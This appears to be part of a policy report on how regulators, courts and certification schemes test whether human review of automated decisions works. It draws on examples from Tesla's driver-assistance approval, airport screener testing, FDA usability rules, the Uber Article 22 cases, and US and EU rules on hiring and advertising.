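The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in April 2026, initially only for the Netherlands. According to Electrek (2026), the testing programme included 1.6 million kilometres on EU roads and more than 4,500 track scenarios. The approval rests partly on Regulation 171 and partly on an exemption. According to heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands*, the exemption lets EU countries approve technologies for which no harmonised rules exist yet.

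RDW says it examined the system for more than a year and a half and that using it correctly improves road safety. IIHS sees no evidence that partial automation in general makes driving safer, and warns that it can make drivers' attention wander. The two statements are compatible because RDW's covers only one system, used correctly. Whether drivers use it correctly depends on how well the car monitors them.

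A US congressman asked the federal road-safety regulator about this in September, after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep at the wheel (Popa 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). The films are a reason to investigate, but they do not give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many drivers the system woke or stopped. The European safety file might help, but Tesla asked to keep it confidential.

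A public authority can also come under pressure from a company it assesses. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) describes emails, obtained by Reuters, in which Tesla pushed RDW to scale back its review and objected to a €365,000 bill. The emails do not show that RDW gave in.

EU countries may vote on wider approval of Tesla's assisted driving system on 15 December, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026). Claims Journal reported in *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) that France will vote in favour. But the European Commission requires safety-related changes to the system first, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*.

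### Airports: fictional threats in real bags

Airports test screeners directly. Threat image projection software adds the image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, or shows a stored X-ray of a whole bag with a threat inside. The screener decides as usual whether to raise the alarm. The software then reveals whether the image contained a fictional threat and records the screener's response.

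In Europe, Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998 requires screeners to have regular training and testing in image recognition, which can take place in a classroom, on a computer or through threat image projection during their work. Airports that choose threat image projection need a library of at least 6,000 images, and the screener must spend at least a third of their working hours on the equipment. The software must not give any sign that a fictional threat is coming.

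Frequent testing lets an airport judge individual screeners. Suppose a screener checks 800 bags a day and one in 100 contains a fictional threat. After 20 working days, the airport has 160 results for that person, whereas the lender in the earlier example had only five for each underwriter. False alarms are harder to count, because a screener who stops a bag without a fictional threat may have seen something suspicious among its real contents.

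Authorities do not usually publish the detection rates they require or achieve, since attackers could use them. In a laboratory study, *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search for tools in images resembling luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. They were not trained screeners, so the size of the effect may differ at an airport.

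Covert tests, in which inspectors try to carry mock weapons through the checkpoint, are more realistic. ABC News reported in 2015 that US screeners had failed 67 of 70 such tests. Covert tests also cover body scanners and searches by hand, so this figure is not a detection rate for X-ray images. It does show why an organisation should not judge its whole process by a test of one step.

Under US law, an airport screener who fails an operational test may not return to that task until they have completed remedial training. For underwriters, the same rule would be fairer than losing a bonus and would also protect the next applicants.

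### Medical devices: fifteen users and no pass rate

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects manufacturers to test a medical device with users before sale if mistakes in using it could cause serious harm. *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), the agency's guidance, covers this test, which is called human-factors validation. The manufacturer runs the test itself, so only the FDA's review of the results is independent.

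The manufacturer first lists the critical tasks, which are those that could cause serious harm if a user did them wrongly or not at all. For an infusion pump, one might be responding to an alarm about air in the tube. The manufacturer then recruits people who resemble the future users and gives them only the training that real users would receive. They perform the critical tasks with the finished design in realistic conditions, while observers record errors and near misses. Afterwards, the participants explain what they think went wrong.

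The FDA does not set a minimum success rate for participants. The manufacturer must analyse the cause of each serious error and show that further design changes would not reduce the remaining risk. If it cannot, it must improve the design and test again, or the FDA may refuse to let it sell the device. The full reports are usually confidential, so the public cannot compare devices as it can compare cars.

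The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, such as nurses and patients at home. The agency cites Faulkner's *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003), in which 60 people tried software for employee time sheets. Faulkner drew random groups from the 60 and calculated the share of known problems each group had encountered. Groups of five found 86 per cent on average, but one found only 55 per cent. Groups of 15 found 97 per cent on average and never less than 90.

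These figures are about finding problems in a design, not measuring how often users fail. The table shows how likely a 15-person test is to reveal an error at least once.

| Share of users who make the error | Chance that at least one of 15 makes it |
|---|---|
| 20% | 96% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 5% | 54% |
| 1% | 14% |

If all 15 participants succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A sample this small usually reveals common problems but provides little evidence that serious errors are rare.

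Suppose 15 underwriters each receive one file in which the software has counted a bonus twice. Six accept the figure, and all six say the screen hides the second payslip. The lender can fix the screen without knowing the exact failure rate. But even if all 15 had noticed the error, 15 results would be too few to certify that underwriters catch 95 per cent of such errors. A scheme could use a small test like this to improve the review screen, then measure the detection rate with the larger seeded test.

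### A scale for how far testing has got

The human readiness scale, a US standard since 2021, describes how far developers have prepared a system for its users. The standard is named after ANSI, the US standards institute, and HFES, a society for human-factors specialists. *Use of ANSI/HFES Human Readiness Level to Ensure Safety in Automation* (Johnsen and Aminoff, 2024) explains the scale's nine levels. Levels 1 to 3 cover concepts and requirements, and levels 4 to 6 cover prototypes and simulations. Level 7 requires tests with representative users in the real working environment. At level 8 these tests use the completed system, and at level 9 the organisation systematically monitors how people and the system perform in regular use.

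Johnsen and Aminoff applied the human readiness scale to an autonomous ferry that people would supervise from a control room on shore. The technology had reached level 4 to 5 on a similar nine-level scale of technical maturity, but the project only partly met human readiness levels 1 and 2. The team had done extensive work on human factors but had not documented it systematically, so a low level can result from poor records as well as from poor design.

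The scale would help a buyer see what kind of test supports a claim. A vendor that has tested its review screen only in a realistic simulation has reached level 6 at most. A scheme could require level 8 for a certificate and level 9 for renewal. The scheme would still need its own limits on missed errors and false overrides, because the levels do not include a required detection rate and experts decide whether a project has met each level.

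### What carries over to credit and hiring

Testers at airports and on test tracks know the right answer because they create the danger themselves. Office decisions are harder to score. A lender can check an applicant's income against payslips, but it cannot be certain whether a loan was a good decision. If it lends to 100 people who each have a 5 per cent risk of default, about five will default even if every decision was reasonable. In hiring, experts may disagree about who was the best applicant.

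In lending and hiring, results also arrive late or not at all. An airport screener learns within seconds that they missed a fictional gun, while a lender may wait years for a borrower to default. An employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have performed. Lenders and employers also lack a common set of test cases comparable to an airport's image library.

These difficulties affect some parts of the work more than others. A shared set of seeded cases is feasible for payslips and tax returns. Employers could build one for facts in an application, such as whether the AI overlooked a required licence, but hardly for who would fit best into a team. A certificate for hiring should therefore state whether the test covered factual errors, clear rule breaches or the quality of the final choice.

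The carmakers' scripted lapses would be the easiest test to adopt, because nobody has to know the right answers. A tester could log in as an underwriter, accept 30 income figures in a row without opening a document, and see whether the software warns them, alerts a manager or stops. A harder version would have the tester open every payslip for one second to imitate real review, much as a driver might hang an ankle weight on the steering wheel to imitate a hand. The test would show whether the lender notices careless review, but testers would still need seeded cases to find out whether careful underwriters catch the errors.

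Eye-tracking cameras are less suited to underwriting. They would be intrusive in an office, and an underwriter can look at a tax return without understanding it. The immediate feedback that airport screeners receive would be more useful. The lender could tell an underwriter about a missed seeded error as soon as the underwriter closes the file.

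## How regulators and courts check claims of human review

When somebody disputes a company's claim that a person reviewed a decision, courts and regulators usually ask the company for evidence of the review. They rarely run tests like those for cars or airport screeners. The outcome therefore depends largely on which side loses if the evidence is missing.

Under the GDPR, the company usually has to prove its claim of human review, because Article 5 requires it to be able to demonstrate that its processing is lawful. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person, such as the refusal of a loan. A company may make these decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. These limits do not apply if a human is genuinely involved, so a company has a strong reason to say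 that one was.

### The Uber drivers in Amsterdam

Uber deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and the drivers went to court. *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes the process Uber presented in its defence. Software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules. Two members of Uber's risk team then made the final decision, following protocols that required them to analyse facts beyond the software's information. An assessor who read only Uber's documents on this process could have concluded that it provided for human oversight, including a second reviewer.

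On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had nevertheless deactivated three of the four drivers by solely automated means. It held that the human part was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court missed several kinds of evidence:

- **Influence:** Uber did not explain how its employees had affected the decisions, according to BDK Advokati.
- **Competence:** TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* quotes the court's finding that Uber had not made the employees' qualifications and level of knowledge clear.
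- **Contact:** The court saw no sign that Uber had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side.
- **Other cases:** WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a case summary, adds that there were no examples or figures for drivers whom the risk team had heard before deciding whether to make a block permanent.

Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before the deactivation. The court found that the interview made actual human intervention sufficiently plausible, so the driver lost on this point. The interview is good evidence that a person took part, but it does not show that this person judged the fraud allegation correctly. The court did not have to decide whether the judgment was correct, because the test under Article 22 is whether a human was involved, not how many errors the human catches.

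Fountain Court, the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer, points out that the lower court had accepted Uber's account of human review. After the appeal, Uber said that it had robust processes and that the rulings concerned only a few British drivers deactivated between 2018 and 2020. The judgment is therefore weak evidence about Uber's reviews in general, but it shows that a written protocol does little to prove human review when a company cannot show what its staff did with it.

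The interview also affected what the fourth driver could find out. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the judgments, Metikoš (2023) explains that the court limited the right to an explanation of the algorithm to solely automated decisions, so the other three drivers won access to that information and the fourth did not. Metikoš criticises this narrow reading because an algorithm can be crucial even when a person makes the final decision, and notes that the Austrian data-protection authority had read the right more broadly in 2020. Under the Dutch reading, a company that proves some human involvement may not have to reveal information that would show how much the human relied on the machine.

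The other drivers had also won access, but in October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied with the order in two drivers' cases. The drivers' union, ADCU, reported the penalties in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*.

### What the Dutch authority expects of a reviewer

The Dutch data-protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has since described what it considers meaningful human intervention. Its draft guide from March, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), draws on court decisions, research and the authority's own experience. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, the draft requires reviewers to have real authority to overrule the algorithm and to use it when warranted. The final version followed on 23 July. Digital Policy Alert's *Netherlands* reports that it requires reviewers to consider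 all relevant factors, including those the algorithm leaves out.

The authority's announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), gives loan applications as an example. Suppose the mortgage lender operated in the Netherlands and an applicant's letter said her job would end next month. The income software reads only payslips and tax returns, so the underwriter would have to be able to take the letter into account. An assessor could check this from the lender's rules and a few files, but would need seeded cases to check whether underwriters overrule the software "when warranted".

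The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens has applied similar expectations to the Dutch tax office (Belastingdienst), which uses automated tools to select tax returns and benefit applications. In *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), the authority advised that the official who intervenes must know how the automated process works. The tax office's 2025 response lists the authority's later concerns, including that human intervention after a selection was not always meaningful, or that the office could not yet demonstrate that it was. The authority asked for a plan by 1 December 2025. An organisation in this position gains little from careful reviews if it keeps no record of them.

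### The 2026 fine

In August 2026 the same authority fined Uber €824.99 million. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* traces the case to complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems deactivated accounts temporarily for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently if the low ratings persisted. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed the fine, which no court has yet confirmed.

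In the 2023 Amsterdam case there were reviewers, but Uber could not show that they mattered. The finding behind the fine is different. The French regulator, which cooperated in the investigation, explains in CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) that the decisions were automated because of a "complete absence of human intervention". The fine therefore does not tell companies how much review is enough. Uber answered that its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, but a company can review some decisions and still let software make others alone.

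A pending class action, *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, extends the dispute to routine decisions. The claimants argue that Uber's software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without human intervention, according to Rechtspraak. Nobody could review each of those decisions, so the case may show whether reviewing the system as a whole can count as human review.

PPC Land reports that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to restructure Article 22, so that a company could use automation alone even where a human could have made the decision. The law would then require human review less often, but a company that claims to provide it would still have to tell the truth.

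### Compliance with one law does not prove compliance with another

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a lender's decisions can still count as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR even if the vendor's software meets Article 14 of the AI Act. The two laws place duties on different parties, and the AI Act's requirements on automation bias are unclear.

In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered a German credit agency's scores. The agency argued that it only calculated a probability and that the bank decided. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By similar reasoning, if underwriters accept nearly every figure from the income software and the loan depends on that figure, a court could treat the software's calculation as an automated decision. A high acceptance rate would then be evidence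 against the vendor as well as the lender. Laux and Ruschemeier think the vendor and lender might even be jointly responsible under the GDPR, which would make it risky for either to rely on the other's certificate.

### The British test

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Companies may take more such decisions than under the old law, but they must inform the people affected, let them comment on and contest the decision, and offer human intervention. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. The government may also specify by regulation which cases count as meaningful involvement.

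*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) shows why the wording is open to dispute. It considers software that warns the reviewer only when its prediction is uncertain. The reviewer may look closely at those cases and rubber-stamp the rest. An underwriter at the lender could therefore be meaningfully involved in one loan decision but not the next, although both files show the same approval.

The paper recommends active, recorded review for legally significant decisions. The log should contain the model's uncertainty, whether the software issued a warning, and whether the reviewer agreed and why. This would let a regulator examine the confident predictions separately. The Information Commissioner's audit toolkit, which sets expectations for caseload, training and independence, gives companies more practical guidance than the Act's words "meaningful" and "involvement".

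### California's three-part definition

California has put its test into binding rules. The regulations of its privacy agency cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must:

1. know how to interpret and use the technology's output to make the decision;
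2. review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision; and
3. have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part. From then on, they must tell people about the technology before using it, give them information about it on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Significant decisions include those on jobs, housing, health care and lending. The state's privacy law exempts much of the data that federal financial-privacy law covers, so the rules apply more clearly to employers than to mortgage lenders.

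Suppose software recommends which job applicants to reject. A recruiter who sees only a score of 62, without knowing what it measures, fails the first part. A recruiter who never opens the applications fails the second, and a recruiter who needs a manager's consent to keep an applicant fails the third. An auditor can test the first part by interviewing recruiters, the second by checking access logs, and the third by checking the software's permissions.

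The definition is much easier to apply than the word "meaningful", and "review and analyse" at least requires more than a click. The definition corresponds to epistemic access and causal power, two of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, but it does not cover the recruiter's workload or motives. The employer is also the first to decide whether its recruiters meet the definition. If it decides they do, it does not have to give applicants any of the notices that might lead someone to question that decision.

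### New York City: how discretion removes the duty to audit

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants under Local Law 144. The audit compares how the tool treats people by sex, race and ethnicity, but does not examine human review.

The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces discretionary decision-making. Under the city's rules, this means relying solely on the tool's output, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgement. An employer that believes its recruiters keep their discretion can therefore conclude that it needs no audit.

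The rule on weights is weaker than it looks. In an invented example, an employer ranks applicants by

0.30 × AI score + 0.35 × interview rating + 0.35 × experience rating.

The AI score has the smallest weight, so this rule does not bring the tool within the law. Suppose AI scores range from 20 to 90, while interviewers give everyone between 70 and 80 and the experience ratings span an equally narrow range. The AI score can change an applicant's total by up to 0.30 × 70 = 21 points, and the two human ratings together can change it by only 7. Whenever two applicants' AI scores differ by more than 7 / 0.30, or about 23 points, the AI alone determines who ranks higher. An auditor would need the individual ratings as well as the formula to discover this.

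For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports (4.6 per cent) and 13 notices to applicants (3.3 per cent). The other employers did not necessarily break the law, since some may not use such tools and others may have decided that the law does not cover theirs. The researchers call the result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer that published nothing has broken the law.

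The city did little to resolve the uncertainty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the responsible city department. The department relied largely on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's hotline, three-quarters of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. The department had also checked 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

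The 17 are only potential violations, but the gap suggests that enforcement had missed many violations. Applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they weren't told about, so a regulator that wants to check claims of human discretion has to select employers itself and ask for their decision records.

The table applies three of the legal tests to software that recommends which applicants to reject. The results are probable readings, not rulings.

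| What the recruiter does | GDPR, Article 22 | California | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every recommendation without opening the application | Solely automated | No human involvement | Covered, because the employer relies solely on the output |
| Reads the application but may not depart from the recommendation | Solely automated | No human involvement | Covered, because the output overrules the recruiter |
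| Reads the application and may depart from the recommendation, but misses most of the AI's errors | Human involvement | Human involvement | Depends on the weight of the output |

A conscientious recruiter who catches few errors would probably satisfy both the GDPR and California's rules, so a company that wins a dispute about human involvement has not proved that its oversight works.

### Evidence behind advertising claims

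Advertising law is better suited to claims about effectiveness, because it concerns whether the advertised statement is true and whether the seller had grounds for it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before they publish it. The amount of evidence required depends on factors such as the harm from a false claim, the cost of producing evidence and what experts in the field consider reasonable. If an advertisement cites a particular kind of proof, such as "independently tested", the seller must have at least that proof.

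In its case against accessiBe, the FTC challenged a claim about meeting a public standard. The company sold website owners a plug-in and advertised that its AI could make any website comply with the WCAG, a set of guidelines on making websites usable for people with disabilities. In January 2025 the FTC alleged that the product failed to do this for basic parts of websites, such as menus, headings and tables. It also alleged that accessiBe had presented paid reviews as independent opinions. The company agreed to pay $1 million, and the final order in April prohibits it from claiming that its automated products can make any website compliant unless it has evidence for the claim.

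The claim resembles a scheme owner's promise that its certificate demonstrates compliance with Article 14. In both cases, business customers buy a product partly to show that they meet someone else's requirements. They can usually confirm that they received the product, but they need expertise to tell whether it works as the seller promised.

Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. According to the FTC's complaint of April 2025, independent testing found that it was 53 per cent accurate on general-purpose content, little better than a coin toss. The company had marketed the tool for many kinds of text, but the model behind it had been developed only for academic writing. Under the final order of August 2025, Workado may not advertise the effectiveness of such products without competent and reliable evidence, and it must keep that evidence.

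An oversight scheme could make the same mistake. A vendor that measures a 95 per cent detection rate using its own experts and simple payslips has no reasonable basis for advertising that rate to lenders whose new recruits handle self-employed applicants. A seal with the words "effective human oversight" but no number would still need evidence that the oversight has an effect, since buyers can reasonably understand the words as a factual claim.

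Both companies settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's allegations, and neither case was about human review. The FTC had also acted against TRUSTe, which sold a seal, for failing to repeat its checks. Given these cases, the FTC could probably challenge a misleading oversight certificate, but it would have to choose to do so. A competitor that sues in a US court is in a weaker position because it generally has to prove that the claim is false or misleading, not just that the seller lacks evidence.

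In the EU, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lets courts and authorities require a trader to prove the factual claims in its advertising. If the trader provides no evidence or too little, the court or authority may treat the claim as inaccurate. The directive protects consumers, such as loan applicants who see a seal on the lender's website, but not the lender that bought certified software.

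### The EU's rule on sustainability labels

Since 27 September 2026, that directive has banned traders from showing consumers a sustainability label unless a public authority established it or it is based on a qualifying certification scheme. A regulator no longer has to prove that the individual label misled anyone. The rule covers only labels about environmental or social characteristics, so it does not regulate seals for AI oversight, but its conditions could serve as a model for them.

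| Condition for a sustainability scheme | What it would mean for an oversight seal |
|---|---|
| The terms and requirements are public | A loan applicant could read what the lender had to do |
| All traders that can meet the requirements may join on fair terms | The owner could not reserve the seal for its insurance customers |
| The owner consults experts and stakeholders | Loan applicants and human-factors specialists would have a say |
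| The scheme has procedures for breaches, including suspension or withdrawal | A lender that switched off its approval step could lose the seal |
| A third party, independent of both the owner and the trader, monitors compliance | The scheme owner could not be the only assessor |

The last condition would have the greatest effect. Nemko's AI Trust Mark could not meet it if only Nemko assessed the products. AIUC would have to explain how its own tests and its power to authorise auditors are compatible with independent monitoring. The rule would also remove seals whose owners publish no requirements, and regulators would not have to investigate each one.

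However, the model's conditions govern how a scheme works without setting how demanding it must be. A scheme with public criteria and a fully independent monitor could still require only a training course and an override button. For AI oversight, a legislator would need to add that a scheme's requirements must support the claim on its seal. Without that addition, the directive's general ban on misleading practices would still apply to a weak scheme with an ambitious name, but the authority would again have to dispute what consumers understood.

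### Whether a certificate has helped a defendant

There is no known case in which a branded certificate of human oversight helped a defendant. The published accounts of the Uber judgment and the 2026 fine do not mention such a certificate. This is weak evidence of how a court would treat one, because AIUC-1 dates from 2025 and GCAIS-STD-006 from 2026, and disputes often take years.

Under the GDPR, an authority must take certificates from approved schemes such as Europrivacy into account when it decides on a fine. A private oversight certificate is ordinary evidence, and a court decides how much weight it deserves.

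In the Amsterdam case, a certificate confirming Uber's protocols would have added almost nothing, because the court already knew about them. An audit file could have been more useful if it documented the reviewers' training, a sample of deactivations and cases in which the risk team had restored an account against the software's advice. Such a file could also harm the company that paid for it. If an auditor reported that a lender's reviewers had accepted five of 60 income figures without opening a document, and the lender changed nothing, a rejected applicant could use the report to show that the lender knew about the problem.
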